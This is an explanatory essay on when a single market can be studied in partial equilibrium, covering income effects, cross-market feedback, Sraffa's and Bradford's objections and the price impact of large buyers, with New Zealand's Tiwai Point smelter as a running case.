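# Large Actors and Partial Equilibrium: When One Market Can Be Studied on Its Own

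## What studying one market on its own assumes

In partial-equilibrium analysis, the analyst studies one market and treats the rest of the economy as fixed. Anyone who draws up a budget does something similar. A shopkeeper estimating next year's electricity bill multiplies today's price by the power the shop uses. The shopkeeper can ignore the shop's effect on the price because it is too small to detect. The same calculation goes wrong for a buyer that takes a tenth of a region's supply, because its arrival or departure changes the price and everybody else's bill.

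New Zealand has a buyer of about this size, an aluminium smelter at Tiwai Point in the far south that uses roughly 13 per cent of the national electricity supply. In July 2020 its operator announced that it would close the plant in August 2021. Electricity futures for 2023 (contracts that fix a price now for power in a later year) then fell by an average of 25 per cent at Benmore, a pricing point in the South Island, and 18 per cent at Otahuhu in the North Island, according to TDB Advisory's *The Financial Impacts of the Tiwai Point Closure* (2020).

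In January 2021 the smelter agreed to stay on new terms until the end of 2024, and within a week Benmore futures for 2022 to 2024 rose by about 20 per cent. The Electricity Authority's *Futures prices respond to Tiwai announcement*, a note from the national regulator, also attributes the rise to low inflows to the hydro lakes and doubts about gas supply, so the smelter accounts for only part of this second price change.

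### Supply, demand and elasticity

In economics, demand is a schedule of the quantities people would buy at each price. Adam Smith already distinguished it from desire, as Boulding and Fox recount in *Demand and Supply*. Supply is the matching schedule for sellers, and the equilibrium price is the price at which the two quantities are equal. Above that price, sellers have goods left over and lower their prices, while below it, buyers cannot buy all they want and bid the price up. New Zealand's wholesale electricity market sets its price through a formal version of this process. MacManus (2026) explains in *What AI data centres could do to your electricity bill* that generators name the price at which they will run, the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first until it has met demand, and the last offer accepted sets the price for every generator.

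Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in price. If a 10 per cent rise in the price of coffee cuts sales by 5 per cent, the elasticity of demand is 0.5 (economists often drop the minus sign). Supply has an elasticity too, and the two together determine how far the price moves when a new buyer turns up. Suppose the newcomer adds x per cent to demand at the old price, and the price then rises by p per cent. Existing buyers cut their purchases by E_d × p per cent, where E_d is the elasticity of demand, and sellers raise output by E_s × p per cent, where E_s is the elasticity of supply. The market balances when the extra output and the purchases given up add up to x, which gives

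p = x ÷ (E_s + E_d)

An invented region uses 5 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year at $100 each, with a supply elasticity of 0.4 and a demand elasticity of 0.1. A new shop that uses 50 megawatt-hours adds 0.001 per cent to demand and raises the price by 0.002 per cent, or a fifth of a cent per megawatt-hour. A new plant that uses 500,000 megawatt-hours adds 10 per cent to demand and raises the price by 20 per cent, to $120. The plant's figures are approximate because the formula is exact only for small changes. The plant's planner, who assumed the price would stay at $100, forecast a bill of $50 million, but the bill is $60 million. The other customers cut their purchases to 4.9 million megawatt-hours and still pay $88 million more than before.

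Most of the error therefore falls outside the planner's own accounts, on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call an effect on people or markets outside the one under study a spillover. The New Zealand regulator made a similar calculation for the smelter. It estimated that keeping the plant open would raise costs to buyers in the spot market, where power sells at the current price, by between 1.6 and 2.6 billion New Zealand dollars over three years, The Spinoff reported.

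### Partial and general equilibrium

The method owes its standing to Alfred Marshall, the English economist whose 1890 textbook, *Principles of Economics*, taught generations of students to think in terms of supply and demand. Marshall argued that the economy was too tangled to study whole, so the economist should take one piece at a time and shut the disturbing causes away "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus". The Latin means "other things equal", and a pound is a pen for stray animals. Marshall knew that these causes still had effects, and he proposed to bring them back into the analysis one by one as it grew more exact.

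Which influences the analyst can safely hold constant depends on the length of time being studied, as Marshall showed with the price of fish. From day to day, the weather moves the price, and the analyst can ignore slow changes in the economy. If a cattle disease makes meat scarce for a year or two, the weather averages out and the number of trained seamen hardly changes, so the price of fish must rise enough to draw old boats and spare hands into the trade. If the higher demand lasts for a generation, young people train as fishermen, and boatbuilders and netmakers work on a larger scale. Unless the sea runs short of fish, the price may then end up lower than it was at the start. The same rise in demand raises the price in one analysis and can lower it in the other because Marshall holds different things constant in each.

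The same reversal may have happened with the smelter. The prospect of its closure had paused or halted several renewable energy projects. In May 2024 it signed new contracts of up to 20 years, and this time forward prices fell. The Electricity Authority's *Forward price dip following new Tiwai smelter contracts* offers two possible reasons. A long commitment gives investors the confidence to build new generation, and the contracts oblige the smelter to cut its use when power is tight. Forward prices had already been falling since late winter 2023, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The smelter still used an average of 575 megawatts in March 2026, according to Finance News Network's *Meridian Energy Reports Strong March Quarter with Retail Sales Growth*.

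Marshall thought the method was dangerous to use over long periods. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Alfred Marshall and the Origin of Ceteris Paribus* (2016), he warned that it takes "violence" to hold broad forces constant for a whole generation, since even indirect influences can build on one another over that time. He saw the greatest risk in industries whose costs fall as they grow, which he noted were also the ones where the method looks most attractive. The economist Joseph Persky, whom the same essay discusses, reads "ceteris paribus" more modestly, as a warning that the analysis may have left something out rather than a claim that nothing else changed.

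The alternative is general equilibrium, which Léon Walras, a French economist, first set out for a whole economy in 1874. In the notation below, D and S stand for the quantities that buyers want and sellers offer, and p for price. For market 1, partial equilibrium requires

D₁(p₁) = S₁(p₁), with p₂ to pₙ and all incomes fixed

while general equilibrium requires

Dᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ) = Sᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ) for every market i at once

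Incomes are no longer fixed in the second version, because people earn them by selling labour and goods at those same prices.

Suppose a tariff would raise the price of French wine by 10 per cent if the price of domestic wine stayed fixed. Some drinkers switch to domestic wine, and its price goes up. This sends some of them back to French wine, whose price rises again. If each wine's price rises by a fraction k of any increase in the other's, the price of French wine rises by 10 ÷ (1 − k²) per cent in total. With k at 0.2 the full rise is 10.4 per cent, and the partial answer of 10 is good enough for almost any purpose. With k at 0.7 the full rise is 19.6 per cent, and the partial answer is only about half of that. In both cases the partial answer gives the right direction.

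### What the analyst holds fixed

A partial-equilibrium forecast rests on at least five assumptions, which its user seldom writes down.

- Other prices do not respond. The shopkeeper assumes that gas, wages and rents stay where they are whatever the shop does.
- Incomes do not respond. This is reasonable when the good takes up a small part of people's budgets, which is one reason why the lecture notes *Partial Equilibrium* start from a market that is a small part of the economy, with no close substitutes or complements. The formal conditions for isolating a market build on this starting point.
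- Laws and public policy stay the same. After the smelter announced its exit, both of New Zealand's main political parties promised to keep it open for some years. In 2023 the regulator permanently changed its rules to deal with very large electricity contracts.
- Tastes stay the same. Marshall's long-run fish story needs the opposite, a public that has lost its liking for meat.
- The actor wants to do well in this one market, and its behaviour there makes sense on those terms.

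The last of the five assumptions is the easiest to overlook. The generators that supplied the smelter sold it power at well below the forward price, but they could lose on that contract and gain on all their other sales. The Electricity Authority's *Inefficient Price Discrimination in the Wholesale Electricity Market* put the possible discount at 125 to 150 million New Zealand dollars a year, and estimated that the smelter's demand raised spot market revenues by as much as 850 million a year across the country. The regulator did not go as far as finding the contracts inefficient, and it thought that all the parties had acted rationally. An analyst who studied the contract alone, and assumed that each side wanted the best price in it, would have misread what the sellers were doing.

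Moving to general equilibrium removes only the first two assumptions. Standard general-equilibrium models still take tastes, technology and usually the legal rules as given. Many also assume that every participant is a price taker, too small for its own buying or selling to change the price. A model of the whole economy can therefore still be wrong about an actor that moves prices, changes the law or alters what people want.

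### Weak coupling

The partial method can work even if everything in an economy affects everything else, because some of those effects are weak. Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, gave the best-known explanation with his idea of a nearly decomposable system. The elements of such a system interact strongly within each part and weakly between parts. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles at its own temperature within a few hours, almost regardless of its neighbours, and the whole building is equally warm after several days. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, expressed this mathematically as a table of the links between all the parts, with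 large entries in blocks along the diagonal (cubicles in the same room) and entries close to zero everywhere else. Economists call links this slight weak coupling. Each block behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other blocks affect it only in aggregate, as the average warmth of one room affects the room next door.

Simon thought that economies mostly have this structure. He observed that the price of a commodity depends significantly on the prices and quantities of a few others, and on some broad totals such as the general price level. His one exception was household consumption, which has strong links to most industries.

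Weak coupling describes how strong the links between markets are now. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how the accuracy of the Simon and Ando approximation depends on the maximum degree of coupling between the blocks, among other quantities. The approximation's accuracy is guaranteed only through those quantities, and they can change. Data centres use about 0.6 per cent of New Zealand's electricity, according to the energy minister, and MacManus calculates that two proposed sites could together draw as much as 13 per cent of current supply. An analyst who found the markets for computing and household power nearly separate at 0.6 per cent would have to check again at 13 per cent. *Simon on complexity* (2013) makes a broader criticism, calling Simon's view of society "significantly incomplete" because it leaves out the later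 theory of complex adaptive systems, in which the parts keep adjusting to one another. This criticism matters most where the actors under study can themselves strengthen the links between markets.

### What makes an actor large

A large actor is an actor, or a group acting alike, whose choices noticeably change prices, other markets or rules. Wealth is not part of the definition, so a billionaire who buys a loaf of bread is a price taker. The smelter was a large actor even when its survival was in doubt. In July 2020 its majority owner, Rio Tinto, said it could not get a power price low enough to make the plant financially viable, and the announcement moved electricity prices across the country.

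Size in this sense also depends on the market. The smelter is a large actor in New Zealand's electricity market, but it appears to have little power to change the aluminium price it depends on. A large actor also does not need to be a single organisation. If households across the whole country switch on heaters on the same cold evening, in a year when the hydro lakes are low, they can raise electricity prices sharply, even though one household's heater has no measurable effect on the grid.

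Whether a market can stand alone for a given question depends on a series of checks, in this order:

1. whether the market meets the formal conditions for isolation;
2. how far the actor moves the price by its own buying or selling, which is its price impact;
3. whether the effects reach other markets and come back, with AI data centres, electricity and memory chips as a case on which to try the first three checks together;
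4. whether laws, politics and tastes stay fixed while the actor operates;
5. whether the actor's aim stays inside the one market;
6. whether many AI systems that behave alike amount to one large actor;
7. whether rules and technical barriers can keep a market separate on purpose when it would not stay separate by itself.

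## Testing whether a market can be isolated at all

A heavy tax on hula hoops would cut their sales sharply but have almost no effect on the markets for cars, doctors' services or orange juice. This example, from O'Reilly's textbook chapter *General Equilibrium*, shows that it is sometimes sensible to study one market alone. Hula hoops meet the three conditions that textbooks usually set: people spend a tiny part of their income on them, they have no close substitutes or complements (goods used together, such as printers and ink), and changes in the hula hoop market barely affect the prices of other goods.

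*Tax Incidence* (Kotlikoff and Summers, 1986), a survey of who ends up bearing the cost of taxes, reduces all this to one requirement, that the market be small relative to the entire economy. This is enough for some questions, but for others it fails badly even when the market is tiny.

### Small budget shares and the composite good

The condition on budgets is there to keep income effects out of the analysis. An income effect is the change in what people buy because a price change has left them richer or poorer. The elasticity of demand splits into two parts:

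E_d = E_c + w × η

E_c measures how much buyers switch to other goods when they receive enough extra income to offset the higher price. The second part, wη, is the income effect, where w is the share of the budget spent on the good and η is the percentage change in purchases for a 1 per cent change in income. If η is 1, the income effect for salt, at a thousandth of a household's spending, adds 0.001 to the elasticity, which is small enough to ignore. For rent, at 30 per cent of spending, it adds 0.3, so a 10 per cent rise in rents cuts the demand for housing by 3 per cent through lost income alone.

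The condition on substitutes and complements lets the analyst treat all other goods as one. The British economist John Hicks justified this in 1939 by showing that if the prices of a group of goods always move in the same proportion, the group behaves like a single good, which economists call a composite commodity. Suppose a household buys bread at $2 and shoes at $50, and both prices rise by 10 per cent. The analyst can add up the household's purchases at the old prices, call the total the quantity of the composite, and call 1.1 its price. Nothing else about bread or shoes matters for the household's choice between the composite and, say, coffee.

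The analyst can no longer treat "everything else" as a single good with one price if the market under study changes the relative prices within that bundle. A coffee tax that raises the price of tea by 5 per cent but does not change the price of shoes violates Hicks's condition, so the analyst has to take tea out of the bundle and study it alongside coffee. General-equilibrium models have the same problem because they also group goods under headings such as "food", as Farrow and Rose (2018) point out in *Welfare Analysis*.

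When both conditions hold, the lecture notes *Partial Equilibrium* express a person's satisfaction as m + φ(x), where m is the money left for all other goods and φ(x) is the value to that person, in money, of x units of the good. The person buys until one more unit is worth exactly its price. This rule does not depend on income, so a pay rise increases m but does not change x. The area between the demand and supply curves then exactly measures the combined gain of buyers and sellers from the market.

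### How small is small enough

Marshall had argued informally that a small budget share means a small income effect. Vives (1987), in *Small Income Effects*, turned this into a theorem. He showed that, under certain assumptions on preferences and prices, the income effect on demand shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of goods. An economy with a hundred times as many goods therefore has income effects about a tenth as large. Two useful results follow. Demand curves slope downward once n is large enough, and the percentage error in the usual estimate of deadweight loss falls towards zero at least as fast as 1/√n. (Deadweight loss is the value that disappears when a tax stops trades that would have benefited both sides.)

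Because the income effect shrinks with the square root of the number of goods, doubling that number cuts the effect by only about 30 per cent. The theorem also doesn't justify ignoring the income effect for housing, which takes a large share of most budgets however many other goods are on sale.

Later work has mostly refined the conditions. Vives's assumptions depended on the numerical strength of people's preferences, which nobody can observe. *A note on small income effects* (Hayashi, 2008) gives an alternative that needs only the order in which people rank their options. It also gives a condition under which preferences over one good, x, and a composite of many others, m, approach the simple form m + φ(x), which connects Hicks's bundle with Vives's theorem.

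A good has to be negligible to have no income effect at all, but a consumer does not care about a negligible good, so it makes no sense to ask what the consumer would pay for it. Hayashi (2013), in *Smallness of a commodity and partial equilibrium analysis*, resolved this problem by imagining a continuous range of goods and defining willingness to pay as a density. Population density is similar, since nobody lives on a single point but the density there is still a meaningful number.

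No real good meets the assumption exactly, so the practical matter is the size of the error, which Hayashi (2017), in *Is the Approximation Error Large or Small?*, takes up. The American economist Robert Willig had already supplied a rule of thumb in 1976. When an analyst uses the ordinary demand curve to measure a household's loss from a price rise, the error as a fraction of that loss is roughly

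η × loss ÷ (2 × income)

If η is 1 and a household with an income of $60,000 loses $300, the error is 0.25 per cent. If the household loses $6,000, the error is 5 per cent. Most analysts would accept either error, because they usually know the demand curve itself poorly. The budget-share condition is therefore the easiest of the three to satisfy, and when a market cannot be studied on its own, the reason is usually its links with other markets.

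### Sraffa's objection

Vives and Hayashi dealt with buyers, but the harder objection to isolating a market concerns sellers. Piero Sraffa, an Italian economist who later worked at Cambridge, made it in two articles in 1925 and 1926. *The Conflict Between General Equilibrium and the Marshallian Cross* (Saglam and Zaman, 2010) traces his argument and the long dispute that followed.

Sraffa asked why an industry's costs should rise as it produces more, as the usual upward-sloping supply curve assumes. The standard answer is that the industry needs more of some input in limited supply, such as land. If the industry uses a large part of that input, its expansion raises the input's price for every other industry that needs it, and the prices of their products rise too. Those products are often substitutes for the first industry's product, as one crop is for another, so demand for that product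 shifts as well. The supply and demand curves are then no longer independent, so the analyst cannot move along one while holding the other fixed.

If an industry uses only a small part of a scarce input, it can draw a little more from other users with hardly any change in its costs, so its supply curve is flat. A rising supply curve is consistent with an isolated market only if the industry uses all of the scarce input, which is rare.

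Sraffa saw a similar problem with falling costs. If costs fall because a single firm gets bigger, the biggest firm undercuts the rest and competition ends. If they fall because the whole economy is progressing, the cause lies outside the industry. For falling costs to fit the method, the savings must come from the growth of one industry as a whole and not accrue to any firm on its own. Sraffa thought such savings were the kind "most seldom to be met with", and concluded that costs should normally be treated as constant for small changes in output. By 1930 his position was stronger, and he wrote of the dispute, "I think it is Marshall's theory that should be discarded".

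Other economists were divided over Sraffa's conclusion. Arthur Pigou, Marshall's successor at Cambridge, came to agree that competitive industries could not have rising costs, but still thought they could have falling ones. In 1931, Jacob Viner kept rising supply curves by allowing an industry's growth to raise the prices of the materials and services it buys, the same effect that Sraffa said would spill over onto everyone else. Much later, Paul Samuelson attributed Sraffa's conclusion to a bias towards older theories of price in which demand plays no part.

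The best defence of Marshall's method is that it was only ever an approximation, and Sraffa partly accepted this. He wrote that no market is perfectly independent, and that a slight dependence does no harm if it affects the original market only indirectly, through another industry's prices and then through demand. He objected to using the method when several industries share an input, because a change in one industry then affects the others directly, and as much as it affects itself.

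Saglam and Zaman extend the objection with a model of 100 farmers, each with a plot that can grow one unit of rice or one unit of wheat. The farmers eat both crops and spend half their income on each. A demand curve for rice should show how much people would buy at each price with their incomes held fixed, but a change in the price of rice changes every rice farmer's income. The curve also depends on how many farmers grow rice, which depends on the price. The market balances when the two crops have equal prices and 50 farmers grow each, but at equal prices no farmer has a reason to choose one crop over the other. If 70 happen to choose wheat and 30 rice, rice costs 2.33 times as much as wheat. If all the farmers expect this to last, they all plant rice the following year.

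Saglam and Zaman's model shows how completely supply and demand analysis of one market can fail when every textbook condition is broken at once. Its two goods each take half of everyone's budget, and both use the economy's only input. Because the model is so extreme, it does not support their broader conclusion that such analysis can only be an exceptional special case. In practice, farming is probably close to the worst case. In Adam Ozanne's simulations, based on a statistical model of British agriculture from 1978 to 1982, supply curves could even slope downward once he allowed for the inputs that farms buy from other industries.

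### The feedback between two markets

How much damage a link does depends on its strength, and two equations are enough to work this out. Let p₁ be the change in the price of the good under study and p₂ the change in the price of a related good. Some event changes p₁ directly by s. If the event is the arrival of one large buyer, s is that buyer's price impact. Each $1 change in p₂ adds a to p₁, and each $1 change in p₁ adds b to p₂:

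p₁ = s + a·p₂

p₂ = b·p₁

Putting the second equation into the first gives p₁ = s + ab·p₁, and therefore

p₁ = s ÷ (1 − ab)

An analyst who ignores the second market estimates the change as s. The true change is s ÷ (1 − ab), so the analyst leaves out a fraction ab of the true change. In the earlier wine tariff example, a and b were equal.

Macmillan's textbook chapter *General Equilibrium Effects in Action* gives a numerical example with corn and wheat, prompted by a 2005 American law that required fuel companies to use large amounts of biofuel, nearly all of which they made from corn. Both grains start at $20 a bushel, and the mandate adds 12 million bushels to the demand for corn. If wheat stayed at $20, corn would rise to $26. But some buyers switch to wheat, which raises its price by $3. Some of them then switch back, which raises the price of corn by another $1.50, and so on in ever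 smaller steps until corn reaches $28 and wheat $24. In this example a and b are both 0.5, and the one-market answer of $6 is a quarter less than the full $8 rise.

The markets in the chapter's exercise on whiskey and rye are more weakly linked. When demand for whiskey falls by 5 million barrels at every price, the price of whiskey drops from $13.33 to $10.67. An analyst who held the price of rye fixed would have predicted $10.83.

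| Case | a | b | Share of the price change that the one-market answer misses | Change in the other price, per $1 change in the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak links (invented) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | $0.10 |
| Whiskey and rye (Macmillan) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6% | $0.25 |
| Corn and wheat (Macmillan) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | $0.50 |
| Strong links (invented) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% | $0.50 |

In the last two columns, the error in the market's own price is a times b, while the effect on the other market is of the order of b alone, which is much larger when a is small. With a and b at 0.1, the forecast for the first market is 99 per cent right, but the other price still moves by a tenth as much as the first. If the first market has sales of $1 billion and its price rises by 10 per cent, its buyers pay about $100 million more. In a related market with sales of $10 billion, the price rises by only 1 per cent,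 but buyers also pay about $100 million more. A study can therefore forecast its own market very accurately even when its assumption that other markets are unaffected is a poor one.

This also shows most clearly what is right in Sraffa's objection. An analyst who draws a rising supply curve for corn because land gets dearer has already assumed that land gets dearer for wheat growers, so b cannot be small. The forecast for corn can still be good if a is small, as it would be if few people cared whether they ate corn or wheat at the going prices, but the claim that wheat growers are unaffected is wrong.

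Weak links can also add up. If the first market is linked to many others that are not linked to each other, the missed share is the sum of the products ab. Thirty such markets, each with a and b at 0.1, produce an error of 30 per cent, as much as the single strong link in the table. An analyst who checks each neighbour separately and finds each one negligible can still be badly wrong about the total.

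When a and b have opposite signs, the one-market answer overstates the change. Macmillan describes a study of American cities by Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner, who found that a 10 per cent increase in road capacity leads to about 10 per cent more driving. A planner who holds traffic fixed predicts shorter journeys. But shorter journeys attract people and businesses to the area, and their cars fill the new lanes. This feedback returns congestion to about its original level, cancelling nearly all of the predicted gain.

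The real corn market fits the model only loosely. Between 2005 and 2011, American corn production grew by 11 per cent and the price of corn more than doubled, while wheat and rice prices rose by two-thirds. The prices of farmland and agricultural chemicals rose by about 50 per cent. Links between the markets through demand and shared inputs would produce this pattern, but a general rise in the cost of food and fuel would produce a similar one, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of the rise in wheat prices came through corn.

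### Bradford's example

In the cases so far, the error from studying a market on its own is small if the market is small enough. David Bradford's *Factor prices may be constant but factor returns are not* (1978) gives a case where this fails. A version of it with round numbers needs only arithmetic.

A hundred equal cities share 10,000 units of capital, such as buildings and machines, so each has 100. Owners can move their capital freely, and it earns the same everywhere. One city then taxes capital at 1 per unit. The city's economist reasons that the city, with only 1 per cent of the capital, cannot affect what capital earns elsewhere. Owners would move capital out until what remains earns 1 more per unit before tax, which would leave them as well off as before. On this view, the tax falls on people who cannot leave, such as the city's landowners.

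Now let the return in every city fall by 1 for each extra unit of capital there, and call the amount that leaves the taxing city x. The return in that city rises by x before tax, so it changes by x − 1 after tax. The capital that left spreads over the other 99 cities and lowers the return there by x ÷ 99. Owners stop moving capital when the two changes are equal:

x − 1 = −x ÷ 99

which gives x = 0.99. The return has fallen by 0.01 in every city. Hardly anyone would notice, and a study comparing the cities would find no difference between them, because the return is the same everywhere. But the fall applies to all 10,000 units, so the owners lose 100 in total. The tax raises 1 on each of the 99.01 units still in the city, or about 99. The owners have lost the whole tax.

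The return falls by 0.01 whatever the slope, and the owners' total loss does not depend on the number of cities. With a million cities of the same size, the fall in the return is ten thousand times smaller, but there is ten thousand times as much capital, so the total loss is still 100. The city's economist was right that the effect on the price of capital is negligible, but wrong to infer that the owners' loss is negligible too.

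The economist was also right about the landowners. Land in the taxing city earns about 99 less because there is less capital to use with it. Landowners in the other 99 cities gain about 1 each, or 99 together, because they have slightly more capital. Gains and losses outside the taxing city therefore nearly cancel, and their sum alone would not show that income had shifted from owners of capital to owners of land.

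Equal cities are doing some of the work. Kotlikoff and Summers set out a general version with two places, A (which has the tax) and B, and from their equations

owners' loss ÷ tax revenue = η_A·K ÷ (η_A·K_A + η_B·K_B)

for a small tax. K is all the capital, K_A and K_B are the amounts in each place, and η_A and η_B measure how strongly the use of capital there responds to its cost. Equal responses give a ratio of 1. If the taxing city's response is twice as strong as everyone else's, the owners lose almost twice the revenue, and if it is half as strong they lose about half. What makes the loss vanish in this formula is an unresponsive taxing city or very responsive ones elsewhere. Being small does not do it.

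William Randolph of the US Congressional Budget Office applied Bradford's reasoning to the American corporate income tax. In his *International Burdens of the Corporate Income Tax* (2006), owners of capital worldwide bear approximately the full burden. Within the United States, workers bear slightly more than 70 per cent of the burden and owners of capital slightly more than 30 per cent. Foreign owners of capital lose an amount equal to just over 70 per cent of the burden, but foreign workers and landowners gain the same amount. These figures assume that capital moves freely between countries and that the world's total stock of capital is fixed. The share borne by domestic workers also depends on how easily foreign goods can replace domestic ones. Randolph reports that Jane Gravelle and Kent Smetters, using a related model, put this share at 73 per cent when foreign and domestic goods are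 very close substitutes and at 21 per cent under a weaker degree of substitution that they considered reasonable.

Economists have a more basic dispute about local property taxes. If residents choose their town for its schools and services, the tax is effectively the price of those services, and the residents pay it themselves. Kotlikoff and Summers thought that Bradford's kind of reasoning was right at least in the short run, but that it would gradually apply less as residents moved between towns. Two decades later, Zodrow (2007), in *The Property Tax as a Capital Tax*, still counted the incidence of the tax among the more controversial issues in local public finance.

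The same arithmetic applies to the shop in the invented electricity region described earlier. Its arrival raised the price by a fifth of a cent per megawatt-hour. Existing customers buy about 5 million megawatt-hours a year, so together they pay about $10,000 more a year. The shop's own bill is $5,000.

### Small and large projects in cost-benefit analysis

The generators receive that $10,000. A government has to count it as both a loss and a gain if it wants to know who loses and who gains, but it can leave the money out if it wants only the total, because the two cancel. Cost-benefit analysis, the method officials use to decide whether a rule or project is worth its cost, relies largely on this cancellation. Hulten's theorem, which gives the value to the whole economy of a productivity change in one sector, depends on a similar argument.

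The cancellation is exact only under strict conditions. *Partial equilibrium versus general equilibrium evaluations or small versus large projects* (Johansson and Kriström, 2018) shows that the one-market and economy-wide rules for judging a project agree when markets are perfect and the project is infinitesimally small. For projects of any real size, the rules generally give different answers.

For example, the planner for the large plant in the same invented region forecast a bill of $50 million, but the actual bill was $60 million. The cost to society is about $55 million, because 400,000 megawatt-hours come from extra generation and 100,000 from other customers who cut back, and both cost between the old price of $100 per megawatt-hour and the new price of $120, or $110 on average. For the shop, the corresponding correction is about 5 cents a year.

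Taxes and other distortions keep gains and losses from cancelling out even when the project is small. Suppose a project raises the price in a neighbouring market by 10 cents, and a million units change hands there. Buyers lose $100,000 and sellers gain $100,000, so the analyst can ignore both. But if that market carries a tax of $2 per unit and the project causes people to buy 10,000 fewer units, the government loses $20,000 in revenue that no one gains. In 1971 the economist Arnold Harberger drew a practical rule from this, that the analyst should study only markets that have significant distortions and that the project significantly affects.

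Harberger hoped the overlap would usually be manageable. Labour is the difficulty, because most countries tax wages and nearly every industry employs people. Farrow and Rose cite Goulder and Williams, who suggested in 2003 that labour taxes therefore create a large gap between the one-market and economy-wide answers.

Official guidance leaned towards the one-market method when Farrow and Rose reviewed it in 2018. In 1992 the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to assume that resources were fully employed and to leave out "multiplier" effects on jobs and output. In 2003 it asked regulators to include important side effects, such as the lower refinery emissions that follow from stricter fuel-economy standards, but did not explain when to model the whole economy. The European Commission accepted in its guidance that the main market captures all the effects if markets are competitive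 and changes are small. Where markets are distorted, it recommended shadow prices, which are corrected to reflect the true cost to society.

Farrow and Rose doubted that the American restriction still made sense, because partial and general equilibrium analysis had come to share most of their theory. They argued from consistency and did not test which method forecasts better. A bigger model also needs more assumptions, and an analyst with poor estimates of the links between markets can easily get worse results from it than from a smaller one.

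Adding a second market creates new ways to mismeasure gains. In *Economic Surplus Measurement in Multi-Market Models*, Zhao, Mullen and Griffith (2005) give an example in which pork and bacon, both made from pigs, are linked through production and demand. To find what shoppers gain from cheaper pigs, the analyst should first measure the gain from cheaper pork with the price of bacon at its old level, and then the gain from cheaper bacon with the price of pork at its new level. They found that analysts who skip this sequence can make significant errors, and they identified published studies that had done so.

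### A short test

An analyst can run through these steps with rough numbers before deciding to study a market alone.

1. Decide what the answer is for. A forecast of the market's own price can survive links that would ruin a claim about other markets or about the total loss of a group of people.
2. Multiply the good's budget share by its income elasticity. If the result is small next to the elasticity of demand, income effects can stay out.
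3. List the closest substitutes and complements, and the other industries that use the same scarce inputs. Guess a and b for each, and add up the products ab. The sum is the share of the price change that the one-market answer will miss.
4. For each linked market, multiply the likely price change by the quantity sold, however slight the change in price.
5. Look for taxes, monopoly or pollution in the markets that step 4 picks out. Where there are any, even a small project can have side effects that do not cancel.

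Applying the five steps to a hula hoop tax turns up nothing worth reporting. With the textbook's figures for corn, step 3 shows that a one-market study would miss 25 per cent of the price rise. Step 4 shows that wheat buyers, whom the study would leave out, pay $4 more per bushel on 24 million bushels, or $96 million more in total.

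## Measuring how much one actor moves the price

The corn and wheat calculation began with a direct change in the price of corn. When a single buyer causes that change, an analyst can estimate its size from the buyer's share of the market and two elasticities.

### The price-impact formula

The formula for a newcomer, p = x ÷ (E_s + E_d), needs two changes when the buyer already takes a share s of the market. (In the two-market equations s stood for the price change itself.) If this buyer raises its purchases by a proportion x, it adds only s·x to total demand. And only the other buyers, who take the remaining 1 − s, give up units as the price rises, so their elasticity E_d has a weight of 1 − s. The price then rises by a proportion

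p = s·x ÷ (E_s + (1 − s)·E_d)

If a buyer with a thousandth of the market doubles its purchases, s is 0.001 and x is 1. When both elasticities are 0.5, the price rises by 0.1 per cent. If a buyer with 40 per cent of the market raises its purchases by half, and the supply elasticity is 0.2 and the other buyers' elasticity is 0.3, the formula gives 0.2 ÷ 0.38, a rise of about 53 per cent.

The formula is for small changes, so the second answer is only a rough estimate. If the supply and demand curves are straight lines, 53 per cent is exactly right. If the elasticities stay constant as the price rises, the same purchase raises the price by about 70 per cent. Nobody knows the shape of the curves that far from past prices, but on either assumption a planner who expected the old price would be badly wrong.

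### Why a large buyer holds back

The same numbers give the elasticity of supply that the buyer itself faces. When the price rises by 1 per cent, sellers and other buyers together release E_s + (1 − s)·E_d per cent of the whole market. The buyer takes only a share s of that market, so as a percentage of its own purchases the extra supply is

(E_s + (1 − s)·E_d) ÷ s

| | Small buyer | Large buyer |
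|---|---|---|
| Share of demand | 0.1% | 40% |
| Elasticity of supply facing the buyer | about 1,000 | 0.95 |
| Cost to the buyer of one more unit, at a price of $100 | $100.10 | about $205 |

The last row differs so much between the two buyers because a higher price applies to everything a buyer purchases. If the large buyer is taking 400 of the 1,000 units in its market, buying four more raises the price from $100 to about $101.05. The four units cost $404 and the original 400 cost $421 more than before, so each extra unit costs it just over $200. If its last few units are worth less than that to it, it gains by cutting back. The small buyer keeps buying until an extra unit is worth $100 to it. Economists call the large buyer's position monopsony power, after the extreme case of a market with only one buyer.

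Suppose each buyer's own elasticity of demand is 0.5 and all the curves are straight lines. The large buyer gains most by buying about a quarter less than it would as a price taker. The price then falls by 27 per cent, and the buyer gains about 13 per cent of its original bill, after allowing for the units it goes without. The small buyer gains most by cutting its purchases by 0.05 per cent, which leaves it better off by about 25 cents for every million dollars it spends. For small shares, the gain per dollar spent is proportional to the square of the buyer's share.

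A forecast that treats the large buyer as a price taker will therefore overestimate both its purchases and the price. But the buyer's reason for restraint depends on paying the same price for every unit. If a contract already fixes the price of its first 400 units, four more cost it only $404, and it has much less reason to hold back.

### When taking the price as given is rational

Strictly speaking, then, even a small buyer is not a price taker. In *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, Postlewaite and Roberts (1976) compared what a consumer gets by honestly announcing the quantities it would buy at each price with what it could get by misstating them to influence the price. Honesty is generally not the consumer's best choice, but under either of two conditions, the most that any one consumer can gain by misstating goes to zero as the number of consumers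 grows.

One condition is that the economy grows by replication, with every consumer copied the same number of times, so that all their shares shrink together. The other is that the growing economy approaches one where equilibrium prices respond smoothly to small changes. Without that smoothness, a tiny trader could conceivably shift the economy from one set of prices to another.

In *Price-Taking Behavior* (1977), Johansen compared this justification with others economists had offered and argued that they complement one another. The justification concerns only the actor's own gain, so it does not show that others are unaffected. In Bradford's example, the owners of capital lost the same total no matter how small the taxing city was.

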